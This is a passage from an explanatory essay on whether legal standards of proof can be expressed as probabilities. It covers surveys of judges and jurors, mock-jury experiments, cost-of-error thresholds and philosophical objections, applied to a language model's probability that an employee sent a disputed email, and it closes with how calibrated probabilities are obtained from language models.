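| McCauliff | 166–175 judges | 45 (13) | 55 (11) | 75 | 90 (7) |
| Seltzer and colleagues | 124 judges | 50 (17) | 54 (5) | 73 (11) | 90 (7) |

The average probability that judges assigned to "beyond a reasonable doubt" hardly changed in 40 years, even though the surveys reached different kinds of judges. Seltzer and colleagues also found that judges' answers barely depended on length of service, type of caseload, or whether they had to stand for election. Individual judges still differed substantially. About 14% of the judges they surveyed put the standard at 80% or below, while 44% put it above 90%.

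Judges disagree far more about probable cause, the standard for searches and arrests. A fifth of the judges in the 2016 article put it at 30% or below, and about one in nine put it above 70%. The average is also close to that for preponderance, although the law treats probable cause as the lower standard. The name may be part of the reason. A Washington, D.C. appeals court has said it is hard to see how a cause can be "probable" when the officer's belief need not be more likely true than false.

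McCauliff's judges also gave different figures to phrases that the law treats as equivalent. They put "preponderance of the evidence" at 55% and its definition, "more probable than not", at 53%. They put "probable cause" at 45% and "reasonable cause" at 41%, although the Supreme Court equates the two. These gaps are small compared with the differences between judges, but they suggest that people respond to a legal phrase's wording as well as its definition.

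Judges who dislike percentages are probably underrepresented in the postal surveys. Several wrote to McCauliff to say that percentages were misleading or unknown to the law. Even among the judges who answered Simon's survey, more than 90% opposed a system in which jurors would estimate a probability and the court would derive the verdict from it.

A witness's numerical rating of her own certainty helped decide one appeal, *In re As.H.* (2004), which Seltzer and colleagues describe. A group of young men robbed a woman in Washington, D.C. About a month later, she picked suspects out of photographs and rated her certainty "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. She gave the same rating at the trial of one of them, a juvenile. The trial court found him guilty on her testimony alone. The appeals court reversed by two votes to one, holding that this level of certainty was not enough without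 other evidence.

The majority relied on Simon and Mahan's survey when it wrote that very few judges, if any, would have accepted 80%, and that all of them would have considered 70% "altogether inadequate". The survey doesn't support either statement, since 31% of the judges set their threshold at 8 or lower, and 8% set it at 7 or lower. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

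The court also treated the witness's rating as a probability of guilt. Nobody had checked how often she was right when she felt "seven or eight" certain, so the rating could correspond to a 50% chance or a 95% chance.

### What jurors answer

Simon and Mahan asked many of the same questions of people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and of sociology students, after both groups had heard a recorded homicide trial and deliberated. The jurors' average for reasonable doubt was 7.9 out of 10. Of the 69 jurors, 11 put it at 5 or lower and 25 put it at 10.

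The jurors' average for preponderance, the civil standard, was 7.7, almost the same as for reasonable doubt, whereas the judges put the two standards 28 percentage points apart. When Simon asked the judges to guess what a jury would say for preponderance, their average was lower, at 6.2.

Later research found even lower figures for reasonable doubt. *Reasonable Doubt* (Contarino, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick assigned 480 jury-eligible adults to six-person mock juries. Each juror heard one of five instructions and then gave the lowest probability of guilt at which they would convict. The average was 76% for jurors told that the evidence must leave them "firmly convinced", the wording the Ninth Circuit uses. It was 67% for an instruction about not having a "real doubt", 59% when reasonable doubt was left undefined, and 58% for both "moral certainty"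 and an instruction not to "waver or vacillate".

Contarino treats the judges' 90% as the correct reading of the law and concludes that jurors misunderstand it. Judges are the better authority on legal doctrine, but nearly a third of Simon's judges gave a figure no higher than 8, the jurors' average rounded up. Some jurors also misunderstand who bears the burden of proof. In a survey of 558 people called for jury duty in Michigan, fewer than a third of those who had sat on criminal juries understood that it was the prosecution. If someone thinks the defendant must prove innocence, the percentage they give is weak evidence of how much proof of guilt they would require.

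Evidence from outside the United States also shows wide disagreement. Contarino cites English research in which jurors considered anything from 51% to 92% certainty enough to convict. Judges in England tell jurors that they must be "sure". In one study, mock jurors disagreed more about the threshold under that wording than under "firmly convinced" or no definition. French criminal courts ask for an inner, personal conviction of guilt. Legal scholars often treat this as equivalent to proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a judge trained in the French standard might give a different number.

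### Whether definitions change verdicts

A person may not use the threshold they state, so psychologists also vary the definition and count verdicts. In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors the same case with different definitions of the three trial standards. Some jurors heard legal wording. Others heard a required level of certainty of 51%, 71% or 91%. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, reproduce the share of verdicts for the plaintiff or prosecution:

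| Definition | Preponderance (51%) | Clear and convincing (71%) | Beyond a reasonable doubt (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wording | 31% | 38% | 43% |
| Percentage | 66% | 52% | 31% |

A stricter standard should produce fewer such verdicts. It did when the standards were expressed as percentages, but not when they were expressed in legal wording. The differences between the legal wordings ran in the wrong direction, but were small enough to be due to chance.

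Jurors who heard the legal wording for preponderance found for the plaintiff or prosecution only as often as jurors told to require 91%. This fits Simon and Mahan's finding that jurors set preponderance almost as high as reasonable doubt. The main problem with the legal wording may therefore be that it makes the civil standard sound too strict, so that plaintiffs would lose cases they ought to win.

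Evidence is mixed on whether adding a number to the legal wording is enough. The combination failed in Kagehiro and Stanton's second experiment, perhaps because the legal wording came first. Kagehiro's later article, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), reports that combined definitions worked, as did numbers alone.

Jurors do respond to verbal definitions when the words differ plainly enough. In a 1976 experiment with 645 students, Norbert Kerr and colleagues told some that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt and others that it was a substantial doubt. Those who heard "any doubt" were less likely to convict. Pi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that verbal definitions have no measurable effect on jurors. The three legal definitions may sound too much alike, particularly to someone who hears only one of them.

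Pi and colleagues make the better argument that numbers would let a court correct for jurors' predictable mistakes. If jurors told to require 80% convicted at 72%, which is nine-tenths of 80%, a court that wanted 80% could tell them 89%, since nine-tenths of 89% is about 80%. This works only if jurors err by a similar amount and in the same direction.

In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson studied two wordings that American states use. One defines the standard as proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in the most important affairs of life. The other defines a reasonable doubt as one that would make such a person hesitate to act. They recruited 200 adults at a British pharmaceutical company and gave them no case to decide. Fifty read each instruction, and the rest read mixtures of the two. On average, people who read the "willing" instruction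 put the standard at 89%, and those who read the "hesitate" instruction put it at 40%. The researchers conclude that the "hesitate" instruction lowers the standard considerably.

The first group said how much *proof* would make them willing to convict, and the second said how much *doubt* would make them hesitate, so the second group's average of 40% can't be read directly as a threshold of proof. Someone who hesitates at 10% doubt is applying a threshold of 90%, but their answer is counted as 10. Read as doubt, the 40% average implies a threshold of about 60%, which would still be low. But the answers varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, that some people may have meant doubt and others proof. The study did not count verdicts, which would have settled the matter.

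Michael Cicchini, a Wisconsin defence lawyer, and Lawrence White counted verdicts in experiments on the closing words of Wisconsin's standard instruction, which tells jurors "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". In their first study, according to Contarino, 16% of mock jurors convicted without that language and 29% with it. Cicchini reports in *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* that a second study also found more convictions with the truth language. Jurors who heard it were nearly twice as likely to think that they could properly convict despite having a reasonable doubt. Jurors who believed this, whichever instruction they had heard, convicted two and a half times as often as those who did not believe it.

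Cicchini adds that jurors who heard the truth language convicted at a "statistically identical" rate to jurors who heard no instruction on reasonable doubt, and takes this as proof that the language cancels the standard. Failing to detect a difference does not prove this. The increase in convictions when the truth language was added is more convincing, since it appeared twice and the instructions were otherwise the same.

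Researchers disagree even about the most promising wording. "Firmly convinced" produced the highest thresholds in Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's experiment, but Dhami and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which the phrase led to more guilty verdicts than leaving the standard undefined. Cicchini proposes explaining reasonable doubt by comparing it with the lower standards, which are easier to grasp. This would at least show jurors how the standards are ordered, which Kagehiro and Stanton's participants evidently did not learn from hearing one definition at a time.

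### Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors

Surveys report what people think the threshold is. Decision theory offers a way to work out what it should be. Let $p$ be the probability that the defendant is guilty, $C$ the cost of convicting an innocent person and $A$ the cost of acquitting a guilty one. A conviction is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C$. An acquittal is wrong with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $pA$. Convicting does less expected harm when

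$$(1-p)\,C < p\,A, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+A}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the civil standard. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91. Among other English jurists, Matthew Hale's ratio of five to one gives 0.83, and John Fortescue's twenty to one gives 0.95.

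The formula also works in reverse, from a threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. A judge who requires 90% is treating a false conviction as nine times as bad as a false acquittal. The judges' average of about 75% for clear and convincing evidence implies a ratio of three to one, and the 79% that Simon and Mahan's jurors gave for reasonable doubt implies a little under four to one.

People disagree about which outcomes the formula should count. A fuller version includes the value of correct verdicts. $C$ becomes the difference in value between acquitting an innocent person and convicting them, and $A$ the difference between convicting a guilty person and acquitting them. Suppose a false conviction counts as −10, a false acquittal as −1 and a correct acquittal as 0. If a correct conviction also counts as 0, the threshold is 0.91. If it counts as +1, because it prevents further crimes,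 $A$ rises to 2 and the threshold falls to 10/12, or 0.83.

The legal scholar Michael DeKay objects that the usual calculation sets the value of correct verdicts to zero without justification. Pi and colleagues reply that the harm of acquitting a guilty person is the lost benefit of convicting them, so adding that benefit counts it twice. Their reply works if Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio already compares the full difference between a wrong and a right verdict for an innocent defendant with the same difference for a guilty one. It is impossible to tell from one sentence whether he meant that, and DeKay doubts that people who quote such ratios are thinking about harm to society at all.

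Blackstone may have meant numbers of people instead, so that courts should free ten guilty defendants for each innocent one they convict. A threshold of 0.91 does not guarantee that ratio. Suppose a court's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and it tries 100 people whose probability of guilt is 0.95 and 100 whose probability is 0.5. It convicts the first group, including 5 innocent people, and acquits the second, including 50 guilty people, a ratio of ten to one. If prosecutors bring another 100 cases with a probability of 0.5, the court acquits 100 guilty people for the same 5 wrongful convictions, and the ratio becomes twenty to one although the threshold has not changed.

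Poor calibration has a similar effect. Another legal scholar, Erik Lillquist, constructed an example in which a threshold of only 70% still frees more than ten guilty people for each innocent person convicted. Pi and colleagues find the example implausible, because four out of seven of the defendants whom Lillquist's jurors consider 5% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty. But they accept the general point. Courts keep some relevant evidence from jurors, such as evidence that would unfairly prejudice them, so even a careful juror's probability may not match how often such defendants are guilty.

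### Why the methods disagree

Judges' answers to the direct question may not reflect how they decide cases. One legal scholar suggested that Simon's judges were stating what they thought was correct doctrine rather than what they would do in court. Jurors know less doctrine, but they too may give the answer that sounds responsible.

An indirect method infers a threshold, called the implied threshold, by comparing people's verdicts with the probabilities they assign to guilt. Simon and Mahan's data allow a rough attempt. Jurors who voted guilty before deliberating put the probability of guilt at 7.8 out of 10 on average if they gave their verdict first, and at 6.8 if they gave the probability first. Everyone who convicts should be at or above their own threshold, so if all the jurors had used 7.9, both averages would have been at least 7.9. Many jurors therefore convicted on less. They may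 still have been consistent, because jurors with low thresholds are the most likely to convict, which pulls the average down. The samples are also small, with about 19 guilty votes in one group and 12 in the other.

Asking for a probability may change the verdict. Of the jurors, 51% said guilty when they voted first, compared with 38% when they estimated the probability first. For the students, the figures were 20% and 9%. Simon and Mahan suggest that putting a number on guilt makes people more cautious. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference, but if the effect is real, researchers who ask for probabilities to infer a threshold also change that threshold.

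Researchers can also ask people to rate how bad each kind of error is, then apply the cost formula to the ratings. With ordinary rating scales, this method tends to give low thresholds. A juror who rates a false conviction 10 out of 10 and a false acquittal 5 has a threshold of 0.67. To reach 0.91, the same juror would have to rate a false acquittal 1, which few people would do if the crime were murder.

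Even two ways of asking about the wording itself give different figures. Dhami and colleagues also had people score how well each percentage from 0 to 100 fitted the instruction, using the membership functions that Wallsten and Budescu developed for probability words. For the "willing" instruction, the best-fitting value averaged 95%, compared with 89% from the direct question. The researchers explain that the direct question asks for the minimum that would be enough, while the scores identify the most typical value. The minimum is the relevant figure for a threshold.

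*Quantifying Burdens of Proof: A Likelihood Ratio Approach* argues that a measure of the standard has to include the juror's opinion before hearing the evidence. The researchers asked people for that opinion as odds and inferred how strong the evidence must be to move them to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They measured strength by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. To reach a 90% probability of guilt, a juror who starts at 50% needs a ratio of 9, while one who starts at 10% needs a ratio of 81. Two jurors with the same threshold can therefore need very different amounts of evidence, and someone who looked only at their verdicts could wrongly conclude that they disagreed about the standard.

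### Where 0.85 falls

Suppose the court has no other evidence about who sent the disputed email and accepts the document-review model's 0.85 as its own probability. In the company's lawsuit, that would satisfy the 94% of Simon and Mahan's judges who set their threshold for preponderance at 8.5 or lower. Only 68% of the jurors set theirs that low, so nearly a third would have rejected the company's claim at a probability that easily satisfies the legal definition.

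Model probabilities can also reach the standard of clear and convincing evidence. All eight judges in *Fatico* who gave a figure put that standard at 75% or below, and 86% of those in the survey by Seltzer and colleagues put it at 80% or below.

A threshold of 0.85 for criminal conviction is below the judges' average and Blackstone's 0.91, but above Hale's 0.83. Convicting at 0.85 makes sense only if a false conviction is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a false acquittal. Yet six of the nine judges in *Fatico* who gave a figure set their threshold at 0.85 or lower, as did 37% of Simon and Mahan's judges and 46% of their jurors. On average, five or six people on a jury of twelve such jurors would be ready to convict at 0.85 before deliberating.

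A court also loses information it needs if the model reports only a word. On the US intelligence scale, "very likely" covers probabilities well below and well above the judges' average for reasonable doubt, and "likely" covers a similar spread around their average for clear and convincing evidence. The scale was designed for forecasts, and its boundaries don't match the thresholds a court needs.

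## Whether a standard of proof can be a probability

The surveys and the cost formula both assume that a standard of proof is a threshold on a probability, a view called legal probabilism. Most legal scholars reject it. Some object only to giving jurors a number, and could accept that a correct number exists. Others argue that no number can be correct, because a claim can have a probability well above the threshold and still not be proved. If they are right, better calibration alone would not make the document-review model's 0.85 count as proof.

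### Why courts refuse numbers

While questioning prospective jurors in *McCullough v. State*, a Nevada trial judge placed the standards of proof on a scale from zero to ten. The judge put probable cause at about one, the civil standard at just over five, and reasonable doubt at about "seven and a half, if you had to put it on a scale". The jury convicted McCullough, but the Supreme Court of Nevada ordered a new trial in 1983. It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and said that any attempt to quantify it could lower the prosecution's burden and would probably confuse jurors.

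The ruling is narrower than that language suggests. A Nevada statute defines reasonable doubt and forbids judges to give juries any other definition. The trial judge had also read out an instruction that the higher court had disapproved in earlier cases, and the reversal rested on both that instruction and the numerical explanation. Part of the court's objection was that 7.5 is too low, and most judges in the surveys would agree. The court has objected to verbal explanations too. In *Collins v. State* (1995), it reversed a man's convictions after a trial judge had called reasonable doubt "a little stronger than preponderance of the evidence".

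The Supreme Court of Connecticut gave a mathematical reason in *State v. Skipper*, a case that depended on the probability of paternity. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The court reasoned that a juror who presumes innocence must start with odds of zero, which no multiplication can raise, so no evidence could ever justify a conviction. In *On Rational Jurisprudence*, Dale (2022) answers that this confuses a belief with a decision. A juror who presumes innocence would acquit if the trial ended before any evidence came in, but need not think guilt impossible.

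If the standard of proof is a probability, jurors also need a probability of guilt to start from before they hear the evidence. The judge Richard Posner proposed 50%, which critics consider far too high for someone presumed innocent. A juror who starts lower needs much stronger evidence to reach the same threshold.

Dale also proves that the threshold model rules out very little by itself. Any juror who would acquit on no testimony and convict on some testimony can be described as applying a probability threshold. This includes a juror who convicts whenever two witnesses have testified, whatever they said. The value of a threshold therefore depends on the quality of the probability a juror compares with it.

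### Tribe's objection to mathematics at trial

Courts had some reason to distrust probability calculations at trial. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a couple's robbery conviction in a case also named Collins but unrelated to the Nevada one. The prosecutor had assumed probabilities for six features of the robbers, such as a blond ponytail and a partly yellow car, and multiplied them to get one in 12 million. There was no evidence for the six probabilities, and the features were not independent. Even if one in 12 million had been correct, it would not have been the probability that the couple was innocent. Among 24 million couples, one would expect about two to have those features, so a couple identified only by those features would have a roughly even chance of being innocent.

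Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that even competent mathematics would do harm. He was answering the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley, who wanted experts to show jurors how to apply Bayes' theorem. In their example, someone has stabbed a woman to death, and the knife bears a palm print that resembles her boyfriend's and would match one person in a thousand. A juror who put the probability that he killed her at 25% before hearing about the print should then raise it to 99.7%.

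The calculation assumes that the boyfriend would certainly have left a print if he was the killer, and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. But a killer may wear gloves, and someone may have framed the boyfriend. When Tribe allowed a 10% chance that a guilty man would leave no matching print and a 10% chance of a frame-up, the probability of guilt fell from 99.7% to 75%. He concluded that people give too much weight to whatever is easiest to count, so putting numbers on only part of the evidence may cause more mistakes than using no numbers. He acknowledged that mathematics can be useful for finding such mistakes, as his own correction shows, but he objected to its formal use at trial.

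Tribe's other main objection would apply even if every figure were right. Jurors who convict at a stated 95% probability of guilt are telling the defendant that they accept a one-in-twenty risk of punishing an innocent person. Tribe knew that courts convict some innocent people anyway, but he distinguished jurors who try to make no mistakes and sometimes fail from jurors whom a court tells to aim for a particular error rate. He thought that demanding certainty, even if nobody can reach it, expresses respect for the accused. Asking jurors for a starting probability would also make them put a figure on their suspicions before the defence has spoken.

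The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) collects several replies to Tribe. Thresholds can vary with the stakes, so jurors need not apply them mechanically, and jurors who are comfortable with numbers should not be overawed by them. A threshold can also help scholars understand how a standard divides errors between the two sides, even if nobody mentions it in court. This last reply concedes much of what Tribe wanted, because his argument is mainly about what jurors should say aloud. His argument leaves open whether the standard is a probability. A wrongful conviction is just as bad for an innocent defendant whether the jury felt certain of guilt or stated a 95% probability.

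### The gatecrasher

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, described a case in which the probability seems correct but the verdict still seems wrong. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, and everyone agrees that only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is therefore 0.501. If the civil standard means any probability above 0.5, A has to pay the organisers.

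Most people think A should not lose on this evidence. Cohen pointed out that the organisers could win the same case against every spectator and so collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid. Yet the threshold leads to fewer mistakes, as probabilists say it does. Courts make 499 mistakes if they find against all 1,000 spectators and 501 if they find for all of them.

People also object when the margin is wider. In another version, a witness sees 24 of 25 identically dressed prisoners kill a guard while the other one hides. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, which is above the average judge's threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but few people would convict a prisoner picked at random. In a third example, an unidentified bus hits a woman in a town where one company runs 80% of the buses. Many people who wouldn't hold the company liable on that basis would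 do so on the word of a witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time. Experiments confirm that people resist verdicts based on statistics alone and prefer more traditional evidence.

The bus example is based on a 1945 Massachusetts case. In 1940, a judge in that state had said that a fact is proved only when the tribunal has "actual belief in its truth". For example, the judge said, the fact that coloured cars outnumber black ones would not justify a finding that an undescribed car was coloured.

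Some scholars think the rodeo is a poor guide to real trials. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) argues that a real lawsuit starts with an allegation about a particular act, rather than with a defendant and the question of whether that person did something vaguely specified. This makes the rodeo artificial, but the bus case starts with a particular accident, and people resist the statistics there too.

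### What the statistics might lack

One answer is that the evidence has too little weight. Weight here means how complete the evidence is, not which side it favours, and it resembles what intelligence analysts call analytic confidence. The evidence scholar Nance argues that a court should have all the evidence a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce. The injured woman might have looked for timetables or paint marks, and if she did not, the court can hold that against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this explains the rodeo case, where the lack of evidence is nobody's fault. But the organisers chose not to issue tickets, so the gap seems at least partly their fault. The prisoners case is harder to explain this way, because no investigation could have found more evidence.

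*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2022) borrows a better example of missing weight from Cohen. Police find an unsigned threatening letter in a murder victim's house, and an expert ties it to the defendant's typewriter with odds of a million to one against coincidence. The jury still has to ask who typed the letter and whether the defendant had an alibi. Jurors may doubt because they lack a specific piece of evidence, and longer odds against coincidence would not supply it.

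Another answer is that the evidence is not sensitive. A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. If A had paid, the number of unpaid seats would have been much the same, and a court relying on the count would still have found against A. A witness who says she saw A climb the fence would probably not have said so if A had paid. Some philosophers think that knowledge requires sensitivity. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue that courts should care about it for a more practical reason. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss 2020) summarises their argument. If courts will find spectators liable on the count alone, paying for admission does not protect anyone from liability, so an opportunist might as well climb the fence.

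The philosopher Martin Smith proposes a different test, normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would take a special explanation for the claim to be false despite the evidence. If a witness says she saw A climb the fence but A actually paid, her statement needs an explanation, such as poor light or a lie. But when the only evidence is the number of unpaid seats, A could be one of the 499 who paid without any special explanation. Even 999 unpaid seats out of 1,000 would give no normic support to a finding against A.

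DNA evidence is the hardest test for these theories. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect only by searching a database for a profile that matches the crime scene. Smith treats the match like the seat count, since a coincidental match needs no special explanation. Enoch and his colleagues do not, because the match is sensitive to guilt, in that an innocent person's DNA would very probably not have matched. Some US appeals courts have accepted cold hits as enough to convict without other evidence. A Missouri court did so in 2008 in a case where the likelihood of another source was one in a quintillion. A defender of normic support must therefore either reject these convictions or make an exception for them.

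Krauss accepts that statistics may lack these properties and asks why a court should require them. He thinks trials exist mainly to find facts, and that refusing accurate evidence harms victims. Someone who might be wrongly convicted has much more reason to care how likely that is than whether the error would need explaining. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross adds that refusing to act on statistics can wrong the injured party. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had cancer caused by a drug sold by several companies, and nobody could tell whose product was responsible. The California courts allowed liability based on each company's market share.

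Other probabilists keep the threshold but deny that 0.501 is the right probability. Some say a court should lower its probability when the evidence is suspiciously thin. Others point out that A also belongs to other groups, such as people with no history of trespassing, whose rate of cheating may be quite different. In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) argues that standards of proof are probability thresholds, but that working out the probability takes causal analysis as well as statistics. Tribe is more moderate than his reputation suggests. In a civil case, he would let the injured party win on a high enough statistical probability if there were a good explanation for the lack of individual proof and no credible evidence on the other side.

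### Proving two things at once

Most claims have several parts, called elements, and this causes a separate problem. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. The evidence makes each element 70% likely, and the two are independent. Each meets the civil standard, but the probability that both are true is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

If the civil standard is a probability above 0.5, a plaintiff can prove every element of a claim that is more likely false than true. Two independent elements, each with a probability of 0.7, have a 0.49 probability of both being true, and with three such elements the probability falls to 0.34. The problem also affects criminal trials. The Nevada court worried that McCullough's jurors might have required only "a 75% chance of each fact being true". At that level, the probability that all the facts are true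 is 56% for two independent facts and 42% for three.

The elements of a claim are often connected, which reduces the problem. If careless driving has a probability of 0.7, and the second element has a probability of 0.9 given careless driving, the joint probability is 0.63. But the problem remains whenever the elements are close enough to independent.

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, gives two answers. The first is that the law requires each element to meet the standard, so there may be no reason to calculate the joint probability. The second is that anyone who does combine the elements should multiply their odds, which gives $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. This second calculation doesn't solve the problem, because it compares the probability that both elements are true, 0.49, only with the probability that both are false, 0.09. It omits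 the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true, in which case the plaintiff should also lose. When that is included, the odds in the plaintiff's favour are 0.49 to 0.51.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggests comparing the plaintiff's claim with each alternative separately. The claim (0.49) is then more probable than carelessness alone (0.21), causation alone (0.21) or neither (0.09). The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that a defendant can deny the whole claim, and that denial has a probability of 0.51. Courts could avoid the conflict by applying the threshold only to the whole claim, but the plaintiff would then have to prove each of two independent elements to about 71%, or each of three to about 79%. Judging each element and judging the whole claim are different rules, and a threshold doesn't settle which one the law should use.

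### Comparing explanations

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject both rules. Under their theory, called relative plausibility, a court compares the two sides' explanations. In a civil case, the more plausible explanation wins. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation that includes guilt and no plausible explanation consistent with innocence. Jurors judge an explanation by how much of the evidence it covers, how simple and coherent it is, and how well it fits what they already know. Nobody needs to assign probabilities, which Allen and Pardo say are "literally just made up by the decision maker".

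Comparing explanations handles the hard cases fairly well. The seat count fits the story that A paid about as well as the story that A climbed the fence, so the organisers have not offered a better explanation. The conjunction problem doesn't arise in the same form, because jurors compare whole stories. But the better of two explanations can still be improbable. Suppose the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.4, the defendant's has 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 belongs to possibilities that neither side raised. The plaintiff's story is then twice as probable as the defendant's but still probably false.

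Lazic argues that the dispute between relative plausibility theory and probabilism confuses two of the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, the description of a task and the description of a method for doing it. A program that turns 5, 6, 1, 8, 3 into 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 is sorting, and someone who criticises its method hasn't offered a rival theory of what it does. In the same way, relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability theory supplies a method. Lazic relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, under which any numerical scale of plausibility that meets certain consistency conditions can be converted into probabilities. The relative plausibility of the two sides' explanations then becomes the ratio of their probabilities given the evidence, which by Bayes' theorem equals the odds between them before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood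 ratio.

The argument does answer the common objection that jurors think in stories and never calculate anything. That isn't evidence against probability as a standard for good reasoning. But the argument doesn't reconcile relative plausibility with a probability threshold. Lazic's ratio compares the prosecution's explanation with the particular story the defence tells, not with every way the prosecution could be wrong. In the example above, the ratio is 2 but the probability is only 0.4, so a court that used the ratio would find for the plaintiff and a court that used a threshold of 0.5 would not.

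Lazic's treatment of missing evidence also leaves the gatecrasher problem unsolved. He suggests raising the likelihood ratio to a power $c$ between 0 and 1, with lower values for less complete evidence, though he concedes that choosing $c$ may be difficult. With even prior odds, a likelihood ratio of 5.7 gives a probability of 0.85, and setting $c$ at 0.5 lowers this to 0.70. But if the seat count is treated as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 501/499, raising that ratio to any positive power still gives a number above 1, so the organisers would win however incomplete the evidence was.

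### What the document-review model would have to add

The company's 0.85 is well above the civil threshold, but it covers only one element. If the company must also prove that the email caused its loss, and causation is 55% likely and independent of the first element, the joint probability is about 0.47, which is below the threshold. A court that applies the threshold to the whole claim would therefore need the joint probability, which the model's output does not include.

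A court that cares about weight would need to know which records the model did and did not examine. The most obvious gap is the login records for the shared account. If the company controls those records and hasn't produced them, the court could refuse to rely on the 0.85 even if it is perfectly calibrated. If the records no longer exist through no fault of the company, the objection is much weaker, and Tribe's view would also favour the company in a civil case. In a criminal trial, he would object to giving the jury the remaining 15% doubt as a number at all.

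Allen and Pardo would want a rival explanation, for example that a colleague used the account, and a comparison of how well each explanation fits the time, content and style of the email. The single figure of 0.85 doesn't give the court that comparison.

The model's figure is sensitive if it would have been lower had someone else sent the email. If the model gives 0.85 only because the employee wrote 85% of the messages from the account, it would give the same figure for every message, including those the employee did not write. The employee would then be in A's position at the rodeo. The company could test this by running the model on emails that other people are known to have sent from the account. If the model still gave 0.85 for the employee, the figure would provide no information specific to the disputed email.

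Normic support is the most demanding requirement. A well-calibrated model is wrong about roughly 15% of the attributions it rates at 0.85, and none of those errors needs a special explanation. The company would need something like a record that the employee had approved the login on a personal phone. If the employee were innocent despite that record, there would have to be a special explanation, such as someone having stolen the phone or tampered with the record. On Smith's view, raising the model's figure from 0.85 to 0.99 would not substitute for this kind of evidence.

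## Obtaining and checking a model's probability

A court that wants more than a probability still needs the probability to be accurate. Researchers get probabilities from language models in four main ways, which can give different figures for the same answer. Anyone who relies on one of these methods therefore has to check it on cases with known answers.

### Four sources of a probability

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single token. Suppose four people could use the shared account. The lawyers show the model the disputed email and ask for one letter, A for the employee and B, C or D for the others. The software then reads the probability of each letter as the next token. If these are 0.68, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the remaining 0.20 is on tokens that aren't options, such as "The". Dividing by the total for the four letters gives the employee 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. Software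 usually reports the logarithm of each probability, $\ell$, so the formula for option $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\exp(\ell_A) + \exp(\ell_B) + \exp(\ell_C) + \exp(\ell_D)}$$

For longer answers, the lawyers can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses this method, called P(True), and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. A log-probability of −0.163 converts to a probability of 0.85. Both methods need access to token probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that companies selling frontier models often restrict this access.

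The lawyers can instead count how often repeated answers agree. This needs no such access, but the model must choose its tokens with some randomness. The lawyers must first group free-text answers by meaning, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model for this. Twenty runs cost about 20 times as much as one and give only a rough estimate. For example, a model that names the employee 70% of the time in the long run has an 11% chance of doing so in at least 17 of 20 runs.

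A user can also prompt the model for a numerical probability, along with the answer or in a follow-up question. This works with any chat model and takes one run.

The fourth source is a hedge that someone converts to a number afterwards, using either a survey of readers or the model's own record. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried both with an early version of ChatGPT, which chose from a list of phrases such as "likely". With numbers from a survey of 123 people, the expected calibration error (ECE) on science questions was 0.166. The researchers then replaced each number with the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions, and the error fell to 0.064. If a model's "likely" answers are right 60% of the time, 0.60 is the better estimate, but a reader who sees only the word will probably still think of about 75%.

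### Early work on stated confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction answers. They paired each answer with a confidence equal to GPT-3's success rate on that type of question, then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token probabilities (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, scoring 0.104 compared with 0.155 for stated confidence.

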